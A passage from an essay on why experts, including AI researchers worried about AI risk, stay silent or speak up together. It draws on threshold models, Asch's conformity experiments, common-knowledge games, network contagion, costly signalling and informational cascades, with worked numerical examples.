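In Kuran's 1989 model, growing private discontent can make a revolution possible but cannot start one by itself, because discontented people still wait for one another. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population privately favours the opposition as strongly as possible, yet nobody says so. People finally act because the penalty for speaking changes, or because they change their expectations of what others will do. Kuran thought the Shah's own reforms had helped the opposition grow in Iran, because a freer press let people see how widespread the discontent was.

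By the same reasoning, worry among experts could build for years without producing one extra public statement, and then a fairly minor event could prompt dozens. The date experts begin to speak is therefore poor evidence of when they began to worry. The change can be quick because, as Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview, people dislike hiding their views and are already looking for a chance to stop.

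Revolutions tend to look inevitable afterwards, which Kuran blames on two mental shortcuts. People give more weight to information that comes easily to mind, and after a revolution they readily remember the signs of discontent. They also expect great events to have great causes, so they overlook accidents and misjudgements. Kuran complains that Marxist historians of the Russian Revolution emphasise the strikes of the preceding decades but tend to miss that strikes were far rarer in the last decade before 1917 than in the one before it.

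After a revolution, participants add to the distortion by exaggerating how early they turned against the old government, because it is prudent to have opposed it for a long time. Kuran notes that, similarly, more people claim after an election to have voted for the winner than did. A researcher who joins a wave of warnings and says he has been worried for years may well be telling the truth, but he would have a motive to say so even if it were false. Kuran admired Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution because it relied almost entirely on documents written before the revolution. For experts, the equivalents would be emails, surveys and drafts from before the first public warning.

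Awkwardly, the theory can fit almost any outcome. If a revolution happens, someone can infer that the thresholds were favourable, and if it doesn't, that there was a gap somewhere. Kuran did predict that revolutions would continue to surprise people, but they might do so for many reasons unrelated to thresholds.

In a rival explanation of 1989, the surprise was that East European governments did not defend themselves as vigorously as China's had a few months earlier, since their citizens had protested before. The historian Stephen Kotkin described the events as an implosion of the communist establishment. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a government that will not shoot lowers every citizen's threshold. But if the danger disappears for everyone at once, many people would protest without anybody's example, and the first protesters deserve less of the credit. Granovetter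 discusses a simpler case from Max Weber. When a shower starts and people on a street put up their umbrellas together, they are mostly reacting to the rain and not to each other. Aidan Clark and Coxon, who spoke within hours of each other, may also have been reacting mostly to a common cause.

### One ally against a majority

We can't rerun 1989 without the first protesters, but psychologists can run a similar test on a small scale. The best-known attempt is Solomon Asch's, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He assembled groups of seven to nine college students and asked them to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. All but one of the students were working for him. On 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer, and the remaining student answered after hearing nearly all of them.

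Asch asked 123 students to judge the lengths of lines in groups where everyone else gave the same answer. When the majority was wrong, the students also answered wrongly 36.8% of the time, while people judging the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never gave in, and some went along nearly every time. Students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but a majority of fifteen was no more effective than one of three.

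Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person gave correct answers, the students made only a quarter as many errors, and even the most compliant of them gave in less often. Asch wondered whether this was because the partner was right or because he disagreed with the majority, so he tried a partner who was wrong too. When the majority chose a moderately wrong line and the partner chose an even worse one, errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner. A partner who was less wrong than the majority reduced the majority's influence by only about a third.

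So a dissenter can free others to speak even when the dissenter is wrong. A researcher who announces that disaster is 90% likely might make it easier for her colleagues to say 10%, because theirs is no longer the most extreme view. The experiment does not establish this for opinions about risk, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the second and third speakers as confirmation of the first, since they may have spoken only because someone else already had.

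Asch also tested what happens when the support disappears. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. While he supported them, 18 of the 27 students never gave in to the majority. After he switched, they gave in about as often as students who had never had a partner. In another version, he left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and the students' errors rose less sharply. If experts respond similarly, a colleague who publicly retracts a warning will discourage others more than one who gives a warning and then leaves.

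The students gave Asch different reasons for yielding. Some decided that they must be wrong, and so changed their view, at least for the moment. Others concealed their view because they did not want to spoil his results, or because they thought that disagreeing revealed some defect in themselves which they had to hide. A partner might help the first kind of student by giving him a reason to trust his eyes, and the second by making him feel less alone in disagreeing.

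In 1971, Vernon Allen and John Levine tried to separate the effect of having an ally from the effect of the evidence an ally provides. They gave participants an ally who wore thick glasses and complained that he had trouble seeing the lines, so his answers were poor evidence about their length. He still reduced conformity, though less than an ally with good eyesight did. Having an ally therefore seems to make dissent easier even when the ally's answers are poor evidence, and more so when they are reliable.

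All these experiments used questions with obvious answers. The right estimate of a contested risk is not obvious, so an expert facing a unanimous group has more reason to wonder whether her colleagues know something she doesn't. That could make her more likely to give in than Asch's students were, although her training might make her less likely to by giving her more confidence in her own judgement. Asch reports in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) that his participants were all white male students aged 17 to 25. A session lasted about 20 minutes and had no bearing on anyone's career. Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 such experiments from 17 countries in 1996 and found that conformity in the American ones had declined since the 1950s, so Asch's percentages are not fixed. The drop in conformity when one person breaks ranks is more useful for this subject than those percentages.

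### A committed quarter

Asch studied one person at a time, so his experiments cannot show a whole group tipping. Damon Centola and three colleagues tried to make groups tip in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited people online and formed ten groups of roughly 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired up the members of a group and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both partners suggested a name for the face without consulting each other, earning money if the two names matched and losing some if they didn't. After enough rounds with different partners, everyone in a group had usually settled on the same name.

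The experimenters then added people secretly working for them, who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. The established name survived when this committed minority made up less than about a quarter of the group, but at about a quarter or more, most of the others switched to the new name. In Granovetter's terms, the added people had a threshold of 0, and enough of them carried the group past its tipping point.

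This is good evidence that a small increase in the size of a minority can have a sudden and large effect on real people, as the threshold model predicts. The 25% figure is much less general. Under Centola and his colleagues' own theory, it changes with how many past encounters people take into account, and in Granovetter's example of a hundred researchers, a single person is enough. We therefore can't assume that a warning will spread through a laboratory once 25% of the staff support it.

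The participants also had an unusually simple reason to switch, because they were paid to match their partners and no name was more correct than another. Whether a technology is dangerous does not depend on what experts call it, so the experiment is a closer match for the conventions of discussing danger than for beliefs about it. One such convention is whether a serious researcher gives a percentage in public or says only that there are "important challenges". A determined minority could change these conventions without changing anyone's private estimate of the risk.

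### Measuring thresholds

Granovetter warned that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Afterwards, one can infer them from the order in which people acted, so someone who spoke after 12 others gets a threshold of 12. But this assumes that the model is correct, and it gives the wrong threshold when the timing has an unrelated cause. A researcher may speak after 12 others because her contract ended that week or because a reporter happened to call her.

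David Dozier ran a better test in 1977, using records from 23 Korean villages that gave the month in which each woman first used family planning. For 18 of the villages, he inferred the women's thresholds from the order in which they had started, then calculated how those thresholds related to the women's other characteristics. He used the results to predict thresholds, and from them the final number of users, in the other five villages. When the characteristics accounted for less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of a standard method that ignored thresholds. When they accounted for more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost exactly right. Granovetter still urged caution, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices.

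No one seems to have done anything comparable inside an expert community. Researchers could ask its members in an anonymous survey how many named colleagues would have to publish a risk estimate before they published their own, and then record who spoke and when. The answers might not be very reliable. In Asch's experiments, the students who gave in to the majority all underestimated how often they had done so, and those who had a partner denied that he was the reason they had held out.

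## What changes when a private opinion becomes public

In Granovetter's simple model, everyone can see who has spoken. But experts often share their worries about a risk with one trusted colleague at a time, so many people in a group can have the same worry without any of them daring to act on it.

### Ten worried colleagues

Suppose ten colleagues on a project all privately think its main risk is serious, and each has been told so in confidence by two or three of the others. Next week their director will ask whether anyone objects to going ahead. Ben, who has heard from Anna and Dev, would object if he could count on both to back him, because he thinks a director can't easily dismiss three people. He thinks each has a 50% chance of backing him. Assuming they decide independently, the chance that both will is 25%, so he plans to keep quiet.

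Ben knows what Anna and Dev think of the risk, but not what they will do, because that depends on what they expect from everyone else. Dev, for example, doesn't know that Anna is worried, so he would expect an objection from Ben to fail.

Now suppose Anna tells a team meeting that she thinks the risk is serious. She offers no new evidence, and Ben already knew her opinion. But he no longer has to guess whether she will speak up, so he only needs Dev to join them, and his chance of getting enough support rises to 50%. Dev was also at the meeting and now knows that Ben would have an ally. Ben knows that Dev knows this, so he might reasonably raise his estimate of the chance that Dev will support him to 80%. If Ben wants better than even odds before he objects, he will now object, although his opinion of the risk hasn't changed.

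Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even if all ten colleagues had confided in one another separately, their shared worry would not be common knowledge, because Ben would not know whether Dev had heard from Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a waiter who tells a guest "It was my fault" when both already know it was. She learns nothing new about the accident, but she does learn that he knows he was to blame, and he knows that she heard him admit it.

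Anna's statement makes only her own opinion common knowledge. If the other nine say nothing, Ben may decide that 80% was optimistic. If they all say they agree, the whole group's opinion becomes common knowledge, and nobody can later claim they didn't know it.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies work in much the same way. He thinks they are powerful partly because they let audience members know what the others know. He applies the idea to advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football championship, whose viewers know that many other people are watching too. Companies whose products depend on consensus will pay large sums for that audience. By this reasoning, Anna achieves more by speaking once at a full meeting than by visiting nine offices.

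### Why private messages are a poor substitute

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game that shows how hard it is, in theory, to replace a public statement with private messages. In a version with invented numbers, two researchers at different companies each gain 10 points if they publish a warning together. A researcher who publishes alone loses 12 points, and one who keeps quiet neither gains nor loses any. The warning is justified only if the first researcher's safety test goes badly, which is unlikely at the outset. If it does go badly, her computer automatically emails his, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

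If he receives no message, the test probably went well, so he keeps quiet. Suppose the test went badly but she receives no confirmation. Either her message got lost or his reply did. The chance that it was her message is 50.25%, slightly more than half, because his reply could get lost only if her message had arrived. If it was her message, he is keeping quiet. So even if he would publish in the other case, her expected result from publishing is

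0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 12 ≈ −1.06

and she keeps quiet too. Now suppose he did get her message and replied, but heard nothing more. He faces the same odds about whether his reply reached her, and he has just worked out that she keeps quiet if it didn't. The argument repeats at every step, so neither researcher publishes, however many messages get through. A phone call would have solved their problem, because each would have heard the other agree.

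Rubinstein himself doubted that real people would hold back after a long run of confirmations. People don't follow such chains very far. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people recognise common knowledge by noticing that an event is obviously public. They asked participants to judge what characters in short stories believed about each other's beliefs. When two characters had witnessed an event together, 63% of participants thought they were justified in attributing endlessly nested beliefs to them ("she knows that he knows that she knows", and so on).

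When one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, 23% still mistakenly thought so. An expert who has heard the same worry from three friends could similarly mistake it for something the whole field openly accepts. She might then speak up expecting support that doesn't come.

### Testing the difference

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested whether people behave differently when they have common knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Players were paired as a butcher and a baker, who could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to earn more by making hot dogs and buns together. Some players learned from a messenger that working together would pay, but not whether their partner knew. Others learned that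 their partner knew too. For another group, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

Thomas gave rounded results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). About 15% of participants tried to work together when they had only private knowledge, about 50% when they knew that their partner also knew, and 85% after the loudspeaker announcement. Changing the payoffs or the number of players made little difference to the 15% figure.

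So half the players took a risk that Rubinstein's researchers would have refused, but the loudspeaker still raised that share by about 35 percentage points, even though players learned nothing new about the profits from it. This is good evidence that people distinguish common knowledge from merely shared knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect would be among experts, because a player whose partner let him down lost a little money but no standing with colleagues.

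*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested what happens when people privately learn their neighbours' opinions. The study recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and grouped them into sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the 29 others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others would agree.

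The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. Nearly all of the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. When the researchers phoned three to five months later, they got these answers about jobs outside the home:

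| The man's wife had... | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| applied for a job | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| had an interview | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| a job at the time of the call | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, and the follow-up relied on the men's own reports and lost about a quarter of the sample. Persuasion cannot explain most of the effect on sign-ups, because the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start. Some men might still have changed their minds on learning what their neighbours thought, but nobody asked their opinion again.

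Bursztyn and his colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, though a man who guesses that 63% of others agree with him doesn't think he is in the minority. The term fits their follow-up better, because men who had not seen the figure guessed that only 44% of their neighbours agreed. In another survey by the same team, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' views much more than men who discussed it often.

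The men saw the figure on their own screens, so their neighbours did not know that they had seen it. Behaviour can therefore change without common knowledge. A man can sign his wife up for job listings whether or not anyone else does the same, so he only has to stop fearing disapproval. Ben, by contrast, needed others to act with him. An expert who keeps her estimate to herself for fear of looking foolish might publish it after reading a private summary of her colleagues' views. But an expert who would refuse to work on a project only if her colleagues also refused needs to know that they have read the summary too and expect her to act on it.

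Agreement on one question may also hide disagreement on a related one. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns on the question of how that work affects the family. Similarly, learning that most colleagues think a risk is serious does not show that they want to stop the project.

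### Who hears it from whom

Few statements reach a whole community as evenly as a loudspeaker would. Most experts find out what colleagues think from the people they know, and the number of those people affects how easily one statement can move them. In the model that Watts (2002) set out in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, each person acts once a certain fraction of their contacts have acted. Someone with a threshold of 25% and four contacts needs to see only one of them speak, but someone with the same threshold and forty contacts needs to see ten. If the threshold is φ and the number of contacts is k, a single contact can move a person when

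φ ≤ 1/k

Watts calls people vulnerable if a single contact can sway them. One person's statement can spread widely only if enough vulnerable people are connected. In a network with very few connections, the statement soon runs out of people to reach. If everyone has many contacts, hardly anyone is vulnerable and most statements don't spread far, but very occasionally one reaches almost the whole network. Watts found both limits in simulations of 10,000 people, each started by a single person. The outcome can depend less on who speaks first than on whether that person's contacts are easy to sway and know others who are.

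A single example should therefore most easily influence researchers with few professional contacts, such as newcomers or staff at a small laboratory. Eminent experts may risk less by dissenting, but they also have more colleagues who stay silent, so each one who speaks influences them less. This assumes that experts treat silence as a reason not to act, as they probably do if they wonder what their colleagues know.

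Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish things people pick up from one contact from things they take up only after several contacts have. News of a resignation is what they call a simple contagion, because someone who hears it once can pass it on. Joining a strike is usually a complex contagion. People want confirmation from several sources because an act may be less risky once others have joined, a claim is more credible when it comes from separate people, and friends' participation makes the act seem legitimate. Emotions can also build up in a crowd. Repeated warnings from one alarmed colleague don't provide the same confirmation as warnings from several.

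Even in a very small network, a second public statement can determine whether anyone else speaks up. Suppose twelve researchers sit around a table like the numbers on a clock, each in touch with the two nearest people on either side. Researchers 1 and 2 publish their estimates of a risk, and everyone else will publish once two of their contacts have. Researchers 3 and 12 are in touch with both of them, so they publish in the first round. In the second round, 4 publishes because 2 and 3 have, and 11 publishes because 12 and 1 have. Two more people publish in each round after that, and all twelve have published after five rounds. If only researcher 1 had published, nobody would have followed.

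Now suppose that researcher 2 loses touch with 4 and gets to know 8, on the far side of the table. News that needs only one source spreads faster because it can jump across. The risky statement, which needs two examples, spreads more slowly. Researcher 8 knows only one person who has published it, and 4 has lost one of the two examples he needed. The statement therefore has to travel around the other side of the table to reach 4.

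| What is spreading from 1 and 2 | Original circle | After 2 swaps 4 for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| News (one contact is enough) | 3 rounds | 2 rounds |
| A costly statement (two contacts needed) | 5 rounds | 7 rounds |

A shortcut across the table would need three connections to spread the costly statement. Two would persuade the first person on the far side, and the third, together with that person's example, would persuade a neighbour. Centola and Macy call this a wide bridge. By their formula, a statement that needs three sources requires a bridge of six connections. In their simulations of much larger networks, a moderate number of random long-distance connections could help if people needed only a few sources, but above a critical number of these connections, the costly behaviour stopped spreading entirely.

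*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges this conclusion. When people's decisions are somewhat unpredictable, a few act before enough of their contacts have, and long-distance connections can then speed up the spread of even behaviour that usually needs several sources. In the circle of twelve, the statement would take six rounds instead of seven if researcher 8 published as soon as researcher 2 had. Real experts are somewhat unpredictable, so one friendship between two laboratories may be more useful than Centola and Macy's result suggests. But such a friendship is still much more reliable for spreading news than for recruiting a second speaker.

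### Chats, conferences, letters and posts

These ideas suggest that experts' usual channels have rather different effects, even when people say the same thing in all of them.

| Channel | Do colleagues know that others have heard? | Sources a listener hears from |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one chat | No | One, often trusted |
| Group chat | Mostly, within the group | Several, if others reply |
| Conference talk | Yes, among those in the room | One, unless others join in |
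| Joint letter | Yes, once the field is discussing it | Many at once |
| Public post | Only once colleagues or the press discuss it | One, at first |

A private chat is good for finding out what a friend really thinks, but it leaves both people in Ben's position. A group chat can create common knowledge among its members, because everyone can see the replies and usually who else is in it. The members also tend to know one another well, which gives each several sources. But a chat in one company creates no common knowledge in another, and a member who leaks a message to a friend elsewhere creates only a single connection.

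Conferences bring people from the companies together, but corridor conversations have much the same limits as private chats. The climate scientists who told Richard Kerr what a secret ballot would show were giving their impressions of one another's views. If the organisers had held the ballot and announced the result, everyone in the room would have known how many colleagues agreed, but not which ones. A show of hands would also have revealed who agreed, but some scientists might not have raised their hands.

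A joint letter is well suited to a risky statement because it presents many names together and none of the signatories has to go first. Readers who know several of them get confirmation from more than one source. If the signatories all belong to one circle, however, most experts may still not know anyone on the list. Organisers can also word the letter and collect signatures in ways that make signing less risky.

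A public post can reach more people than any of these, but its author may not be able to tell which colleagues have seen it. A researcher who reads it alone at home is rather like the residents De Freitas and colleagues describe, who watch vandalism through cracks in their curtains without knowing who else is watching. Colleagues show that they have seen the post when they reply under their own names or discuss it at work. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that social media can also supply several sources over long distances, because large networks of peers can reinforce one another online. This applies best to researchers who already follow many of the same people.

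Public posts are often most effective at reaching outsiders, who may then put the question back to the experts. If a journalist asks ten researchers whether they agree with a colleague's warning, each has to agree, disagree or decline to comment. A researcher who would never have raised the subject may find it easier to answer a direct question, and if the answers are published together, colleagues can see how much support the warning has. But he may have to answer in the journalist's terms, such as whether the technology will kill everyone, when he would rather discuss a particular failure. His employer may also forbid him to answer, in which case colleagues can infer little about his opinion from his silence.

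Coxon's warning was familiar to AI researchers, but the reaction to it seems to have followed this route. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that his comments became a global conversation, which many researchers saw as an opportunity to call for caution. Some began urging their executives to pause development until better safeguards were in place. Outside attention may have emboldened them, but they were also discussing the posts with colleagues, and we cannot tell from the report which mattered more.

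## How much each further statement proves

As more experts repeat a warning, a listener has to decide how much each new statement should change their belief. Twenty statements can be much stronger evidence than one or barely stronger, and the listener can't tell which from the number alone.

### What a costly statement shows

People tend to give more weight to a statement that hurts the speaker than to one that doesn't. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this makes sense. An employer can't observe applicants' productivity before hiring them, but can observe their education. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, counting psychic costs as well as money.

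Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants don't get the education, because 2 − 1.5 would leave them with only 0.5. The more productive ones do, because 2 − 0.75 leaves them with 1.25. The employer can then tell the two kinds apart, even if the education taught the applicants nothing.

This works only because education is a greater burden for less productive applicants. If the burden were the same for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A costly signal is therefore an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the belief or quality it indicates, and even a very expensive act may not meet that condition.

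Someone who hears a warning wants to know whether the speaker believes it. Two researchers might each lose 10 points of standing by giving the same warning. The one who believes it would also gain 12 points, partly from a better chance of preventing a disaster and partly from no longer hiding her view, so she would come out 2 points ahead. Her colleague, who doesn't believe it, would only lose the 10. But if a publisher offered each of them a book contract worth 15 points for giving the warning, both would come out ahead, and listeners could no longer tell who was sincere. The charge that AI warnings are marketing rests on this reasoning.

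A likelihood ratio measures how far a statement should move a listener. Here it is the chance that a believer would make the statement, divided by the chance that a non-believer would. The listener multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. In the following invented example, the listener starts by thinking there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a researcher privately considers her company's system dangerous.

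| | Telling worried friends that she is worried too | Resigning in protest |
|---|---|---|
| Believers who would do it | 60% | 4% |
| Non-believers who would do it | 30% | 0.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 20 |
| Chance she is a believer if she does it | 33% | 83% |
| Chance she is a believer if she doesn't | 12.5% | 19.4% |

The resignation is much better evidence of belief, although hardly any believers resign. The listener learns almost nothing about a researcher's beliefs from her staying in her job, since 96% of believers would have stayed too.

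Spence modeled people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. In his model, what they give up to send a signal makes it credible in place of a reputation. Few researchers resign in protest more than once, so listeners usually can't check how earlier resignations turned out. Someone who has published forecasts for twenty years has a track record and may be credible without giving anything up.

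However, a speaker's sacrifice can only show that she is sincere. Suppose engineers become worried about 60% of dangerous designs and 30% of safe ones, and a listener gives a particular design a 10% chance of being dangerous. If he becomes certain that an engineer is sincerely worried about it, the likelihood ratio is 2 and he should raise his estimate to about 18%. If she had given up her house as well as her job to warn him, the answer would still be 18%, because the sacrifice doesn't make her any better at telling dangerous designs from safe ones. To raise it further, he would need some reason to trust her judgement more, such as learning that she had seen a test result that other engineers hadn't.

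### Who marched in Leipzig

Demonstrating in East Germany was a dangerous public statement. In June 1953 the government violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. Then, on 25 September 1989, citizens of Leipzig began to march on Mondays. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, analysed 42 of the Monday demonstrations, which took place in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She argued that they made public some previously hidden information about the regime. Citizens knew their own grievances, and the turnout gave them some idea of how many others shared them.

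In Lohmann's theory, who marches matters as well as how many. Observers discount committed opponents of the government, who would march anyway. People with moderate views march only if they think the regime is bad enough to justify the risk, so their presence is much more informative. Observers also compare the turnout with what they expected, so a crowd of 10,000 can be impressive one week and disappointing another.

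How much an action proves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the action is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a dissident has a 90% chance of marching whether the regime is bad or mediocre, the ratio is 1, and seeing a hundred dissidents march shouldn't change an observer's estimate of the regime. If a moderate has a 5% chance of marching against a bad regime and a 0.5% chance of marching against a mediocre one, seeing one moderate march multiplies the odds that the regime is bad by 10. Similarly, a warning from a researcher who has warned about every new system for a decade is weaker evidence than the same warning from someone who defended the last five.

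Lohmann prefers this kind of evidence to surveys. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his colleagues questioned 1,300 citizens of Leipzig about the protests, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) objected that respondents had no incentive to answer accurately and already knew that the protests had succeeded. Opp replied that survey data reveal much more about the protesters' attitudes than her formal model, which he thought made unrealistic assumptions. He has a point about motives, because a march doesn't show why someone joined it. But her objection is hard to answer when people are asked what they had expected, since they couldn't forget how the protests had ended.

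Turnout is an imperfect measure of discontent too, as an example in Lohmann's article shows. Ten people would each gain 1 point from a change of regime, which happens if at least three revolt. Each person who joins loses between 0 and 1 point, and only she knows how much. Everyone's expectations about the others are correct in three cases: nobody joins, each person has a 3.6% chance of joining, or each has a 28% chance. The revolt succeeds less than 1% of the time in the second case and about 57% of the time in the third, although the ten people want change equally badly in all three.

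### When later speakers ignore their own evidence

Lohmann called the Leipzig protests an informational cascade because each demonstration informed people who were deciding whether to join the next. In the better-known model, from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), people in a cascade copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. In one of their examples, a journal referee learns that another journal has already rejected the paper he is reading. Because he can't judge its quality perfectly, he reasonably leans towards rejecting it. A third referee who hears about both rejections leans further towards rejection.

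In the model, experts must declare, one after another, whether a design is "dangerous" or "safe". The two are equally likely at the start. Each expert has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. She hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, and she tosses a coin if both possibilities seem equally likely to her.

The first expert has only her own test to go on, so she announces its result. If the second expert's test agrees with that verdict, she repeats it. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and she tosses a coin. When the design is in fact dangerous, the first two verdicts come out as follows:

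| First two verdicts | How this can happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dangerous" | Both tests are right (49%), or only the first is right and the coin favours it (10.5%) | 59.5% |
| Both "safe" | Both tests are wrong (9%), or only the first is wrong and the coin favours it (10.5%) | 19.5% |
| One of each | The tests disagree and the coin favours the second | 21% |

For a safe design, the first two probabilities are the other way round.

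Now suppose the third expert has heard "safe" twice, but her own test says "dangerous". By Bayes' rule, the chance that the design is dangerous is

(0.195 × 0.7) / (0.195 × 0.7 + 0.595 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

So the third expert says "safe". She wants to be right and isn't afraid to disagree, but the two earlier verdicts outweigh her one test. She would have given the same verdict if her test had come out "safe", so the fourth expert learns nothing from it. The fourth expert is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every expert after that. Even a hundred unanimous verdicts then rest on the tests of only two people, and the second may have decided by tossing a coin.

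If the first two experts disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third starts afresh, as if she were the first. Sooner or later two verdicts in such a pair agree and everyone after that repeats them. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5) ≈ 24.7%

An expert who relied only on her own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so listening to all her predecessors barely helps her. If 21 of these experts had instead announced their test results at the same time and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only 2.6% of the time.

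Having the best-informed expert speak first can even be harmful. If the first expert's test is right 75% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second expert defers to her whatever his own test shows. Everyone after him does the same, so all their statements rest on one person's test. If the first expert had been slightly less reliable than the others, the second would have announced his own result, and everyone after him would have had two tests to learn from. Bikhchandani and his colleagues conclude that society may be better off if the least well-informed people decide first, though they found it hard to imagine this order arising naturally. In practice, the first warning to attract attention often comes from someone eminent.

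Cascades are also fragile because the thousandth verdict adds no evidence, whereas social pressure usually gets harder to resist as more people conform. A public test slightly less reliable than one expert's private test can therefore be enough to make people use their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private tests are right 75% of the time and there is no public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if one public test result comes out per thousand people, on average, and to 98% if ten do. They also cite a village in New Mexico where the share of growers using a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

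Outsiders can get a rough idea of why experts conform by watching how they respond to a modest new finding. If experts agree because they are copying one another, the finding should quickly change many of their verdicts. If they agree because dissent is punished, it may change their private views without affecting what they say.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with two urns. One contained two light balls and one dark, and the other contained two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn without telling the participants which. Each participant privately looked at one ball from it, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed aloud which urn it was. Participants earned money for correct guesses. A cascade formed in most of the rounds in which early guesses made one possible. Some participants followed the others to a wrong answer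 when their own ball pointed to the right one.

Hung and Plott (2001, *Information Cascades*) repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded participants for agreeing with others, as some real proceedings do. They too observed substantial cascades. However, Huck and Oechssler (1999, *Informational cascades in the laboratory*) doubted that people were reasoning as the theory assumes. In their experiment, participants' choices fit the simple rule of following one's own signal much better than they fit Bayesian updating.

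Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that most participants stuck with their own evidence when they would have earned more by following others. The average participant went against her own evidence only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1. The third expert in the example above faces odds of only about 1.3 to 1 (57% to 43%), so if she resembled the average participant, she would have announced "dangerous".

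That would have been a mistake for her, but it would have helped everyone after her, because her verdict would have contained new information. Public statements by experts may therefore be more informative than the theory predicts. But a participant who guessed wrong alone in one of these experiments lost only a little money. Professionals also risk their reputations, so they may have much stronger reasons to copy, as Scharfstein and Stein argued.

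### What a number or a reason adds

The cascade depends on the experts saying only "dangerous" or "safe". Suppose they gave the probability of danger instead, and the first two tests both came out "safe". The second expert would say about 16%, so everyone would know that his test had agreed with the first. The third would then say 30% if her own test came out "dangerous" and about 7% if it came out "safe". Either way she would think the design was probably safe, but the fourth expert could work out what her test showed and add it to his own evidence. Bikhchandani and his colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the correct one.

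Real experts round their estimates, which hides some of this information. If everyone in a field says either "around 10%" or "very low", a researcher whose evidence moves her from 8% to 12% will probably give the same answer as before. She may also have adjusted her number to suit her audience. Even an honest, exact number is hard to interpret unless the listener knows whose estimates she had heard before settling on it.

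Listeners can better judge how much a further statement adds when the speaker gives reasons. If five engineers each put the risk at 20%, they might all be relying on the same failed pressure test, in which case the fifth estimate adds nothing to the first. If each is relying on a different failure, the listener should probably put the risk well above 20%. The listener can't tell which is true from the estimates alone. Saying only "I agree with my colleague" is even less useful, because it leaves unclear whether the speaker has any evidence of her own.

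### Counting overlapping evidence

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much overlap reduces the value of extra opinions. Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ² (a measure of their typical size), and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

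m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty speakers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent speakers, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in each speaker's error comes from something they all share, such as a misleading test result or a mistaken assumption they learned as students. Averaging their estimates cancels out individual errors but not the shared one.

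| Correlation between errors | 5 speakers | 20 speakers | 100 speakers |
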